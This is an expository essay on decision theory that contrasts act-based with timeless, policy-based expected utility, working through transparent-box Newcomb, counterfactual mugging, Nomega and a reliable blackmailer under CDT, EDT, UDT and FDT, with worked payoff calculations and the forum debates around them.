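# Never Paying a Blackmailer Who Can Predict You: Expected Utility over Timeless Policies

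## What it means to judge a policy timelessly

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. For each option, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the option with the highest total. Probabilities change as the agent learns things, and the rule doesn't settle whether the agent should average over everything that might have happened to it or only over what can still happen given what it has seen. Both averages usually favour the same choice, but they can favour different ones when somebody has predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. Blackmail is a simple example.

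Suppose a blackmailer knows you have done something that would ruin you if it came out. He predicts how people react to threats extremely well, though not perfectly, and he threatens only those he expects to pay. You have just received his letter, which demands one dollar. You are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes roughly this case in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) and says that of course you should pay, because losing a dollar is far better than being ruined and it is too late to avoid being threatened.

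Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, defend the other answer, that you should refuse even with the letter open in front of you. A blackmailer like this one rarely writes to people who would refuse, so if his mistakes are rare enough, those people do better on average than people who would pay. The two sides can agree on the facts of the story and the arithmetic and still reach different answers, because they average over different things.

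### Two averages

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might observe, for example "refuse whenever threatened". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) defines it as a map from observations to actions. An agent's *disposition* is the fact that it would follow a given policy. An agent can have a disposition its whole life without ever meeting the situation that would trigger it, and a predictor can still try to detect it, for example by studying the agent's brain or source code. A *payer* is an agent disposed to pay when someone asks or threatens, and a *refuser* is one disposed not to. A *reliable predictor* is stipulated to foresee the agent's choice with a small, stated error rate.

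The *act expected utility* of an act is its average value given everything the agent now knows, including the fact that a threat has arrived:

A(a; x) = Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

Here a is the act, x is everything the agent has observed, and the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o | a, x) is its probability if the agent does a, given x. In the blackmail case, x includes the letter, so every outcome in which no letter comes has probability zero. Those outcomes add nothing to the sum, even though agents who refuse to pay usually don't receive a letter.

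The *timeless expected utility* of a policy is its average value over all the situations that might have arisen, weighted by their probabilities before any observation:

T(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

Here the policy π replaces the act, and x no longer appears. P(o | π) is the probability, before the agent has observed anything, that outcome o occurs for an agent with policy π. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, used a formula of this form in a procedure. The agent first computes the formula's value for every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, without looking at any input. It keeps the best mapping, and when an input arrives, it looks up the corresponding output.

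If what the agent gets in each situation depends only on what it does in that situation, the timeless sum splits up by situation:

T(π) = Σ P(x | π) · A(π(x); x)

An agent who has read the letter is working with a single value of x and picks the act with the highest A. The timeless sum has a term for every x, weighted by P(x | π), the probability that an agent with policy π ends up in that situation. If the weights were the same for every policy, the best policy would consist of the best act in each situation, and the two methods would agree. Most everyday decisions are like this. For example, a habit of carrying an umbrella under dark clouds does not make dark clouds more or less frequent. But when a predictor acts on what he foresees, the agent's policy affects the weights, so the two methods can disagree.

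In the blackmail case, the weights are q, the probability that the blackmailer threatens a payer, and r, the probability that he threatens a refuser. D is the sum he demands, and L is the loss if he carries out the threat. A payer's timeless expected loss is therefore qD, and a refuser's is rL.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the best-known prediction puzzle in 1960. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Gary Drescher with a version that has transparent boxes, and in that version the two averages are very far apart.

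Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can see into both boxes and may take box B alone or both. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind if it saw that both boxes were full. For simplicity, let a dollar be worth one unit of utility.

If an agent's policy is "take one box whatever you see", the predictor foresees this 99 times in 100 and fills box B. The other time, box B is empty, and the agent still takes only that box and gets nothing. The policy's timeless expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Under the policy "take both whatever you see", box B is full only when the predictor is wrong, so the timeless expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

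When the agent stands in front of the boxes, it can see what they contain. If box B is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 and taking only B yields $1,000,000. If B is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking only B yields nothing. Act expected utility therefore favours taking both boxes by $1,000 in either case, while timeless expected utility favours the one-box policy by $979,000.

Those are two of the four possible policies. The other two mix the responses:

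| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Chance that box B is full | Timeless expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | 99% | $990,000 |
| take one | take both | 99% | $990,010 |
| take both | take both | 1% | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | 1% | $10,010 |

The policy in the second row is best, by ten dollars. This predictor responds only to what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes, so the agent gains nothing by leaving the thousand dollars next to an empty box. Judging policies timelessly therefore favors giving up money only in the situation where the agent's readiness to do so changes what it is likely to find.

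The result also holds for predictors much less accurate than 99%. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking one box whatever you see is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both whatever you see is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × p. Taking one box is therefore the better policy whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin flip. The threshold is this low because the $1,000,000 the predictor controls is a thousand times the $1,000 at issue in the choice.

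Many people still find it absurd to walk away from a visible $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 once you arrive. She is right 99% of the time, and your life is worth $1,000,000 to you. You are now safe in the city and must decide whether to pay. In money terms this matches the decision in front of two full boxes, yet plenty of people who would take both boxes would pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions so sensitive to wording deserve little trust. That seems fair, but if people want to pay because they owe the driver something, a possibility Yudkowsky and Soares note, their willingness is not evidence for timeless evaluation either.

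### What the four theories compute

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early statement of the theory in 1978. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce, 2009) gives a formula for evaluating an act. The agent lists the hypotheses about how what it cares about might depend on its act, finds the act's utility under each, and weights each utility by the probability it assigns to that hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice can't alter the contents of the boxes, so a CDT agent takes both.

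*Evidential decision theory* (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work in the 1960s, tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected outcome, treating the act itself as evidence about the world. If box B were opaque, as in Newcomb's original puzzle, an EDT agent would take it alone, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is inside. Its average payoff would be $990,000 for taking box B alone and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures as before. With transparent boxes, the agent takes both because it already knows what is inside and its act gives it no further evidence.

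CDT and EDT thus both maximise act expected utility, but they interpret the "if" in P(o | a, x) differently. The difference matters when the box is opaque, but not when the agent can see inside. Oddly, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold before approaching the transparent boxes, because it expects to end up poorer if it sees inside them. Yudkowsky and Soares use this result as an objection to EDT.

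Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent chooses the policy with the highest timeless expected utility and follows that policy whatever it observes. For example, a UDT agent leaves the thousand even when it sees a million in box B. Wei Dai (2009) proposed UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, and Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010.

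In Dai's first version, from 2009, the agent picked the best output for the input it had received, without updating its probabilities on that input. Suppose such an agent sees a coin flip and can ask for $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have answered differently had the coin landed the other way. If it expects that it would have said $10 in that case, it says $10 too. LessWrong's reference article *Updateless Decision Theory* explains the repair, which is to choose both answers at once, as a single policy. The agent then gets $20. "UDT" here means the repaired version.

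Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper, an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anything computes it, including in a predictor's model of the agent. Suppose an FDT agent sees two full boxes. If its procedure returns "take both" in response, the predictor's model would have returned the same answer, so box B would probably have been empty, and the average payoff is $11,000. If the procedure returns "take one", the average is $990,010, so the agent takes one.

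UDT and FDT agree about the transparent boxes and about refusing a reliable blackmailer. They differ in how to work out P(o | π). Dai's approach stays close to EDT and conditions on the agent's output, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares draw a graph of what depends on the output and trace the consequences through it. Nobody has a general method for drawing that graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The relevant part of the graph is fairly clear for a predictor who by stipulation models the agent well, but much less clear for one who goes by some trait that tends to accompany refusing.

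### What "timeless" means

"Timeless" means only "before observation". The expected-utility sum weights each situation by its probability before the agent learns which one it is in. The agent can do this calculation at any time, including while holding the letter. It does not have to believe that refusing now changes the past and stops the blackmailer from writing. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that their agent accepts ordinary physics and thinks no signal passes from its choice to the earlier prediction. They compare the choice and the prediction to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Given 6288 + 1048, both show 7336, though neither has influenced the other.

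Despite its name, an agent following Yudkowsky's earlier "timeless decision theory", first discussed in 2009, does not maximise timeless expected utility as defined above. *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, presents FDT as the successor to that theory and says that the older theory mistakenly conditioned on observations.

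A policy's timeless expected utility doesn't depend on when it is calculated, so judging a policy timelessly is also different from judging it early. Suppose the predictor studies the agent and fills the boxes on Monday night, and the agent first sees them on Wednesday. If offered a binding promise to take only one box on Monday morning, a CDT agent would accept, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill box B. On Tuesday it would refuse, even though it still hasn't seen the boxes, because they are already filled and the promise would only cost it $1,000. An EDT agent would accept on both Monday and Tuesday, since making the promise is good evidence that box B is full, but would refuse on Wednesday. The timeless expected utility of taking one box is $990,000 on all three days.

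## Counterfactual mugging: where the best policy is to pay

In the transparent-box problem, an agent's policy affects what it is likely to see. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a case where the policy doesn't affect what the agent sees, only what it would have received if a coin had landed the other way.

Omega, the usual name in these discussions for a superhuman predictor that never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had never heard of the game until now, so you had no chance to sign a contract that would fine you for refusing. Omega will never come back, and nothing else depends on whether you pay.

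Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and, if physics describes many parallel worlds, lands the same way in nearly all of them. You therefore can't assume that another version of you is collecting the $10,000.

### What each policy is worth

Before the toss, a payer has an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000, so the timeless expected utility of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A refuser never loses or gains anything, so refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed tails, the act expected utility of paying is −$100 and that of refusing is still $0.

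The two averages diverge here for a different reason than they did with the boxes. The coin alone determines whether Omega asks for money, so payers and refusers are equally likely to be asked. But what the agent gets on heads depends on what it would do on tails, and an agent that picks the best act for each side of the coin separately ignores that dependence. In the blackmail case, the best policy is instead to refuse, because the predictor's response leaves payers worse off.

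Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose it predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability p. A payer gets the $10,000 on heads with probability p, and a refuser gets it by mistake with probability 1 − p. Paying has an expected value of $5,000 × p − $50 and refusing has an expected value of $5,000 × (1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 0.505.

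If the error rates differ, let a be the chance that Omega recognises a payer and b the chance that it mistakes a refuser for one. Paying is better whenever a − b is more than 0.01. For example, if Omega recognises only 30% of payers but mistakes only 5% of refusers for payers, paying is worth $1,450 and refusing $250. If Omega predicts that everyone will pay, it is right about every payer, but refusers also collect the $10,000 on heads, so refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $4,950.

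Paying can also be the best policy when the coin is far from fair. If Omega predicts perfectly and heads has probability h, paying has an expected value of $10,000 × h − $100 × (1 − h), which is positive whenever h is above 1/101, or just under 1%. Below that, never paying is better. Never paying is also better with a fair coin if the prize is smaller than the $100 Omega asks for.

These figures treat every dollar as equally valuable, but the prize is large enough that this assumption hardly matters. If an agent's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each extra dollar adds less utility, paying a perfect predictor is still the better policy if the agent starts with more than about $101.

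### After the coin has landed

A CDT agent refuses because paying would cause only the loss of the money. An EDT agent also refuses. Paying would be good evidence that Omega would have rewarded it on heads, but the agent already knows the coin landed tails, so it can't expect a reward. A UDT agent pays because it follows the policy worth $4,950. LessWrong's reference article on the case gives the same three verdicts. It adds that Yudkowsky listed the case in July 2009 among the problems his timeless decision theory couldn't solve, shortly before Dai proposed UDT.

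Nearly everyone agrees that if you could commit before the toss to paying, you should. They disagree about whether someone who made no such commitment should pay after seeing the coin land tails.

The usual argument for paying is that you would want to be the sort of person who pays. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines Omega telling you that the coin landed heads, and that it would have given you $10,000 if it hadn't simulated you refusing to pay on tails. You would then wish you had been a payer. The commenter concludes that if you want to be someone who does a thing in a certain situation, you had better do it when the situation arises. Another commenter replies that the coin has already landed, so the two sides are no longer equally likely, and paying now doesn't raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000.

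Chris Leong developed that answer in a 2019 forum discussion about why anyone should pay. He accepts that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but he claims that this is irrelevant to someone who knows it didn't. Repeating the $4,950 calculation therefore doesn't answer him. He also points out that someone who acts as if they had promised to take one box in Newcomb's problem usually finds a million dollars in it, while someone who acts as if they had promised to pay Omega only loses $100.

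Abram Demski, who has written widely on updateless theories, replied that a decision theory is a method for handling situations you haven't met yet, so you should judge it by the results you expect from it now. Paying does better by that test, because you can't yet rule out either side of the coin. Demski argues that a CDT or EDT agent that applied the test to its own future decisions would turn itself into a UDT agent, and would then have no reason to turn back when Omega arrived. An EDT agent would be arguing in a circle if it insisted on judging each decision by the expected value at the moment of making it, because that is already EDT's own standard, and any theory could be defended the same way.

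Demski also argues from consistency. It is reasonable to set out for a grocery store and turn back when you hear that it's closed, but it would be strange to decide to go even if it is closed and then turn back on hearing that it is. Demski thinks a CDT agent does something like the second. When it considers the mugging in advance, it wants its future self to pay if the coin lands tails. Then it learns that the coin did land tails, the case it had already considered, and refuses.

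Leong accepts all of this for future muggings, but he is asking about one that is already under way, where the agent is stipulated not to have thought ahead. He also suspects that an argument good enough to persuade people to pay $100 might not persuade them to give up a hand. Demski concedes that how an agent handles a single mugging is more or less up to the agent, and that the only clear mistake is to refuse forever. He adds that much of his argument breaks down for agents with limited computing power.

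Demski's case seems strong for anyone who reads about the problem before meeting Omega. Such a person can decide in advance to pay, and would be inconsistent if they later refused. The case is weaker for someone who first thinks about the problem after the coin has landed, because refusing contradicts no preference they held earlier. To show that this person should pay too, Demski needs the further premise that people should follow the policy they would have chosen if they had thought about it beforehand, which Leong denies.

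Some people try to avoid the dispute by suggesting that the person being asked to pay might be a simulation. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by running one simulation of you and telling it that the coin landed tails. If you can't tell which you are, you might think you are equally likely to be the real person on tails or the simulated one on heads. Paying costs $100 in the first case and causes the real you to receive $10,000 in the second, so it is worth $4,950 on average and even a CDT agent pays. This argument works only if Omega predicts by simulation and the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. It also changes the question, since the agent no longer knows that the coin landed tails.

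Paying can also be defended as a hedge. Suppose you give a 2% chance to the view that $4,950 is the right figure to act on, and 98% to the view that you would just lose $100. Then 2% of $4,950 is $99 and 98% of $100 is $98, so paying comes out $1 ahead. That might settle what to do if Omega turned up, assuming you can weigh the two views on one scale, but you still wouldn't know which view is correct.

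Everyday comparisons are less helpful than they look. A commenter under Nesov's post describes a lottery with two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Plenty of people would repay him, as they would Parfit's driver. But Bob did you a favour, you will see him again, and he might have given you the winnings whether or not you were someone who would repay him.

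Scott Garrabrant prefers a poker game in which nobody seems to be playing a trick. In LessWrong's summary of the rules, you draw a card that is either high or low, with even chances, and may show it. An opponent who knows how you play, but can't see your card unless you show it, then states the probability that it is high, and you lose the square of that probability in dollars. Showing a low card reduces your loss to zero. But if you always show low cards, an unshown card must be high, so you lose a dollar whenever you draw a high one. That policy loses 50 cents on average, whereas never showing a card loses 25 cents every time. When you keep a low card hidden, you give up 25 cents for the sake of a high card you didn't draw, which is the same kind of sacrifice as paying Omega.

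### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and a forum member called cousin_it independently came up with a symmetric version of the mugging, called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. With a perfect predictor, the four policies have the following payoffs.

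| Policy | If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails | Timeless expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. Refusing saves $100 on either side of the coin if you hold fixed what you would have done on the other, but an agent that always reasons like this ends up with nothing. Payers therefore do better on both sides, whereas in the original mugging they do better only on average and are definitely worse off when they see tails.

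This is a problem for anyone who refuses to pay the original Omega on the principle that you should ignore what you would have done in situations you know aren't real. In the symmetric game, following that principle loses you $9,900 of actual money.

It doesn't follow that you should pay in the original case. A commenter on Leong's post pointed out that an agent can pay in the symmetric game for purely selfish reasons. The agent might expect that it would have responded the same way to the opposite result, which makes paying now good evidence that Omega is about to give it $10,000. If an EDT agent thinks its two responses match with probability m, paying is worth $10,000 × m − $100 and refusing is worth $10,000 × (1 − m), so it pays whenever m is above 0.505. The same agent would refuse in the original mugging, because it gets no money from Omega on tails whatever it does.

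Leong agreed that paying in one game doesn't commit anyone to paying in the other. He suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that an agent couldn't simply assume its two responses would match. This makes the selfish argument harder to make, but the payer still gets something back in the world it is in. Demski calls a case "all-upside" if following the better policy also benefits the agent in its actual situation, and "mixed-upside" if the benefits go to the agent in a situation that could have happened but didn't. Counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside, so anyone arguing for paying has to show that what would have happened on heads still matters on tails, which the symmetric game doesn't do.

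### A rival predictor

The only predictor so far, Omega, rewards people who would pay. A commenter on Nesov's post soon invented an opposite, whose name later writers spell "Nomega". Nomega tells you about the mugging and, without asking you for anything, predicts whether you would have paid if Omega had asked you for $100. If you would have refused, Nomega gives you $10,000.

To make the comparison even, suppose that Nomega also tosses a fair coin and rewards refusers only on heads. Let w be your prior probability of meeting Omega and v your prior probability of meeting Nomega. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × w, and refusing is worth $5,000 × v, so refusing is better if Nomega is more than 0.99 times as probable as Omega. In the commenter's version, Nomega doesn't toss a coin, so refusing is worth $10,000 × v and is better if Nomega is more than 0.495 times as probable as Omega.

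A UDT agent can't easily dismiss Nomega on the grounds that it has met Omega and not Nomega. A CDT or EDT agent could do so, although it would refuse Omega anyway. If a UDT agent may disregard Nomega because it has met Omega, a critic can ask why it may not disregard heads because it has seen tails. The agent has one policy for what to do when Omega asks, and that policy earns or loses money in the world with Nomega as well as in the world with Omega.

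Defenders of paying do better to argue about the probabilities themselves. To describe Nomega, you have to describe Omega's game and then add a being that cares how you would play it. Some priors (the probabilities an agent starts with before observing anything) favour simple hypotheses by halving the probability for each extra binary digit in the description. With such a prior, one extra digit makes Nomega half as probable as Omega, which is enough to make paying the better policy if Nomega tosses a coin, and two extra digits are enough even if it doesn't.

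You can also invent a third being, about as complicated as Nomega, that rewards people who would have paid Omega, and the two might roughly cancel out. And if adding a rival that the problem doesn't mention were a legitimate objection, it would work against almost any thought experiment in decision theory. These replies are reasonable when the rival is merely invented. But if an agent had good reason, before meeting Omega, to think that rewards for refusing were about as common as Omegas, refusing would be its best policy, and meeting Omega wouldn't change that.

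### Which prior?

The usual calculation gives heads a probability of one half. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) questions where that number comes from. You didn't know about the coin until Omega told you, and by then you also knew that it had landed tails. So you never knew the rules of the game while thinking heads and tails equally likely. To calculate the expected value of $4,950, you have to imagine knowing the rules but not the result.

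To follow the policy you would have wanted to commit to, you need to know which state of knowledge to choose it from. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to such policies, finds this problem the most worrying thing about them. You could choose from what you knew this morning, or from what you knew as a child, when you may have belonged to a religion you have since given up and would have committed to some foolish policies. You could instead imagine a much cleverer child who knows everything relevant except how the coin landed, but nobody was ever in that position, and Carlsmith sees no clear rule for what such a person should remember and forget.

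The choice can be expensive. Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) starts from a mugging in which Omega returns a week later, makes the same offer and explains that it is using the same coin flip. An agent with a fixed prior still assigns heads a probability of one half, so if it paid the first time, it pays again. If Omega returns every week for a year, the agent hands over $5,200. The whole series was worth 52 × $4,950 = $257,400 under the agent's prior, though the agent has known since the first visit that it will never receive any of that money. Anyone who thinks the agent should eventually stop has to explain what it has learned by then that it didn't know in the first week.

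In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin suggest a partial remedy for AI systems that might adopt an updateless policy early on, before they have thought of some relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to include it and then judge its policy again from the revised prior. A forum critic objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The three replied that the agent is doing what would have been best by the prior it now thinks it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. In a comment under Demski's essay, one of them mentions philosophical reflection on how to set a prior as a second reason for revising one.

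This gives a sensible treatment of Nomega. An agent that had never imagined such a being would add it to the prior, with whatever weight it deserved, and evaluate the policies again. Learning that the coin had landed tails still wouldn't justify refusing to pay, since the agent knew from the start that both outcomes were possible, or would have known if it had known of the game. But the remedy still relies on there being a prior the agent should have had, and people may disagree about that as much as about paying.

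### A digit of pi in place of the coin

The question of the prior is even harder when no coin is involved. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Omega works out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, finds that it is 8, and asks you for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid when it was even. Most people have no idea what the digit is, so beforehand they would assign a probability of one half to its being odd, and paying would again have an expected value of $4,950. Unlike the result of a coin toss, though, the digit could never have been different.

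Nesov thinks this difference shouldn't matter. He imagines an agent as a program that calculates the digit, checks whether it is odd and pays only if it is. Suppose the game is about the 10,001st digit, which is 5. The program pays when run normally. But to find out what the agent would have done with an even digit, Omega replaces the result of the check with "not odd". The altered program doesn't pay, so the agent doesn't get the $10,000.

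A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what you would have done if a fact of arithmetic had been false, because the answer depends on how Omega chooses to alter you. For a claim such as "1 is even", it is hard to say where Omega would make the change. Nesov agreed that a fact is harder to alter alone when more of an agent's thinking depends on it, but he expected the same idea to extend to such cases.

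The objection is weaker if Omega tells the agent what the digit is. Omega can run the agent's program on the message "the digit is even" and see what it does, whether or not the message is true, so the digit works just like a coin. The objection is stronger when the agent calculates the digit itself. If the digit is odd, a correct calculation never returns "even", so nothing obviously determines what the agent would have done if it had got that result.

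In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, a 2012 forum discussion, one participant proposed that Omega look for the shortest proof that the agent pays if the digit is even and the shortest proof that it refuses if the digit is even, then believe whichever is shorter. Another participant pointed out that an impossible assumption implies anything, so if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, there is also a very short proof that the agent refuses if the digit is even. The agent could then lose the $10,000 because of a fact about pi rather than its own disposition.

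Even if Omega has a good way of predicting, the agent must still decide how long to treat the digit as uncertain. An agent that now assigns probability one half each to odd and even would want its future self to pay, even after seeing a proof that the digit is even. To the future self, this can look like handing over money because 2 + 2 = 4. To stay consistent, the agent must keep the old probabilities permanently, however obvious the arithmetic becomes.

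With a perfect predictor, paying is the better policy only if the prior gives a probability above 1/101 to "odd", the result that would have brought the $10,000. An agent whose prior already included the 10,000th digit would give "odd" no probability and would rightly refuse. Demski accepts this consequence. He thinks that what a CDT agent knows when it turns itself into a UDT agent determines which muggings it will pay in. Of two agents with the same goals and knowledge today, one could therefore pay Omega while the other refuses because it looked up the digit before settling on its prior.

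## Blackmail by a reliable predictor: the case for never paying

In counterfactual mugging, payers do better on average than refusers, but refusers can do better when the predictor is a blackmailer. However, a refuser who does receive a threat loses far more than $100.

Schwarz introduces the problem with a story in which Stormy discovers Donald's indiscretion and considers blackmailing him. If she demands money, Donald could refuse and expose her, but that would also reveal his indiscretion and hurt them both, so he would rather pay. Stormy can work this out, which gives her a reason to make the demand. If she knew that Donald would expose her even though it would hurt him too, she would leave him alone. Decision theorists have traditionally described this as a case where someone would be better off irrational.

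Since then, the argument has mostly been about Schwarz's one-dollar case, where he clarifies that the blackmailer is fallible and the situation never recurs. The fallibility matters because a perfect predictor would never have written to someone who refuses to pay, so a refuser could object that the situation is impossible. One commenter on Schwarz's post made this objection, and Schwarz answered that he meant all his predictors to be fallible.

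The ordinary reason to refuse is to send a signal to future blackmailers, since a blackmailer who learns that you pay can come back and ask for more. Any decision theory can take that into account. Schwarz rules out a repeat, so the only remaining reason to refuse is that refusers seldom get blackmail letters.

The blogger omnizoid, who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gave a more extreme version in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023). Every year, a blackmailer threatens one person, and the chance that this person wouldn't give in is one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). This year he threatens to share your most embarrassing secrets with everyone in the world unless you give him a dollar. omnizoid thinks it would be crazy not to pay.

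### How blackmail compares with counterfactual mugging

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to omnizoid that the case seemed analogous to counterfactual mugging. He thought he would pay Omega in that problem, but found blackmail harder. He tentatively suspected that the extreme numbers brought in unrelated puzzles about weighing tiny probabilities and tiny harms against enormous ones.

The analogy is good up to a point. In both cases, the agent has just learned something that makes the act favoured by the best policy a pure loss. Paying Omega loses the agent $100, and refusing the blackmailer ruins the agent's life. CDT and EDT agents avoid the loss by refusing Omega and paying the blackmailer, while a UDT agent pays Omega and, if the blackmailer is reliable enough, refuses him. Both cases are also mixed-upside in Demski's sense, because whoever takes the loss gets nothing back for it.

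Your policy affects the average differently in the two cases. It doesn't affect whether Omega asks you for money, but it does affect whether a blackmailer sends you a letter, just as it affects what you are likely to see in the transparent boxes. Once a letter has come, your loss depends only on what you do.

Half of all payers therefore lose $100 to Omega however well it predicts, whereas a more accurate blackmailer ruins fewer refusers. A refuser who receives a letter also knows that the blackmailer has misjudged them, but someone who hears Omega's request learns nothing about Omega's accuracy.

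The mugging and the blackmail also differ if the predictor works by simulation. In the mugging, even a CDT agent pays Omega if it can't tell whether it is the simulation and it cares about the real agent's money. Some people argue that a CDT agent would similarly refuse the blackmailer, but this depends on what the agent expects itself to do. Suppose the blackmailer shows the letter to one simulation of the agent and posts a real letter if the simulation pays.

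If you expect to pay, you expect both a simulated letter and a real one, so you think you are equally likely to be reading either. If you are the simulation, refusing saves the real you $1, but if you are real, you lose almost everything by refusing, so you pay. If you expect to refuse, you think the blackmailer would almost never post a real letter, so you are almost certainly the simulation. Paying would then bring a letter to the real you, who would refuse and be ruined, so you refuse. Each expectation leads you to act as you expected, so a CDT agent could end up either paying or refusing. In the mugging, by contrast, the agent pays whichever choice it expects to make.

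### How reliable the blackmailer must be

Recall that a payer's timeless expected loss is qD and a refuser's is rL, where q and r are their chances of getting a threat, D is the demand and L is the larger amount that a threatened refuser loses. Never paying is the better policy when rL is less than qD, which is the same as

r / q < D / L

This assumes that the blackmailer always carries out his threat against people who refuse and leaves people alone once they have paid.

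Only the ratio of r to q matters, so refusing can be better even if the blackmailer threatens few people. Suppose he demands $1,000, threatens a $1,000,000 loss, and targets 2% of payers and 0.001% of refusers. Payers lose $20 on average and refusers lose $10. If he threatened a tenth as many people in each group, the averages would fall to $2 and $1, and refusing would still be better.

Now suppose that he threatens everyone he expects to pay and nobody else, and that he misjudges payers and refusers equally often, with error rate e. Then q is 1 − e and r is e. Never paying is better when eL is less than (1 − e)D, which works out as

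e < D / (D + L)

The table gives this limit for three threats. It also gives the average losses if the blackmailer is wrong 1% of the time.

| Demand | Loss if you refuse | Never paying is better if the error rate is below | Payer's average loss at 1% error | Refuser's average loss at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000,000 | about one in a million | $0.99 | $10,000 |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | about 0.1% | $990 | $10,000 |
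| $1,000 | $10,000 | about 9% | $990 | $100 |

A predictor who is right 99% of the time therefore makes refusing the best policy in the third case but not in the first two. In counterfactual mugging, Omega only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time for paying to be the better policy.

Refusing the blackmailer requires a much more accurate predictor than paying Omega does, because the stakes are reversed. With Omega, you give up $100 for a chance at $10,000, so even a slight tendency to reward payers makes up for the $100. Refusing the blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to avoid losing $1 or $1,000, so his mistakes have to be very rare. A blackmailer only slightly better than a coin flip is accurate enough if the demand is almost as large as the threatened loss, but the required accuracy rises as the demand shrinks. Refusing is a bad policy against almost any fallible predictor when the loss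 is so much larger than the demand, which is also part of why accepting ruin over a dollar seems absurd.

A commenter called James made a similar point to Schwarz in 2022. If someone threatens you with a loss of $100,000, James thought, you probably shouldn't pay a demand for $99,000 but probably should pay a demand for $1. He assumed that a fallible blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of his prediction. If the blackmailer does this with probability u, and otherwise threatens all payers and no one else, then q is 1 and r is u. Refusing is the better policy at $99,000 if u is below 99%, but at $1 only if u is below one in 100,000. James concluded that an FDT agent would pay if the demand was small enough.

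Schwarz agreed that an FDT agent might pay the dollar, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. He only needs there to be some highly reliable but imperfect blackmailer whom the agent would refuse even over a dollar. With a $1,000,000 loss, a blackmailer with an error rate of one in ten million is reliable enough. But James was right that "extremely reliable" is too imprecise to determine the best policy. A blackmailer who made one mistake in 100,000 would also be extremely reliable, and the best policy would be to pay him.

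The limits in the table treat every dollar as equally valuable, which made little difference in the mugging but can matter here. Suppose an agent has $1,010,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Losing $1,000,000 is then about 4.7 million times as bad as losing $1, so the blackmailer can be wrong at most about once in 4.7 million cases. Ruin that money can't repair would lower the limit further.

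Repeated demands, by contrast, make never paying easier to defend. If paying once meant paying $1 a week for fifty years, D would be $2,600 instead of $1, and never paying would be better at any error rate below about 0.26%. Schwarz stipulates that the situation never recurs, which makes refusing harder to defend even as a policy and also removes its value as a signal.

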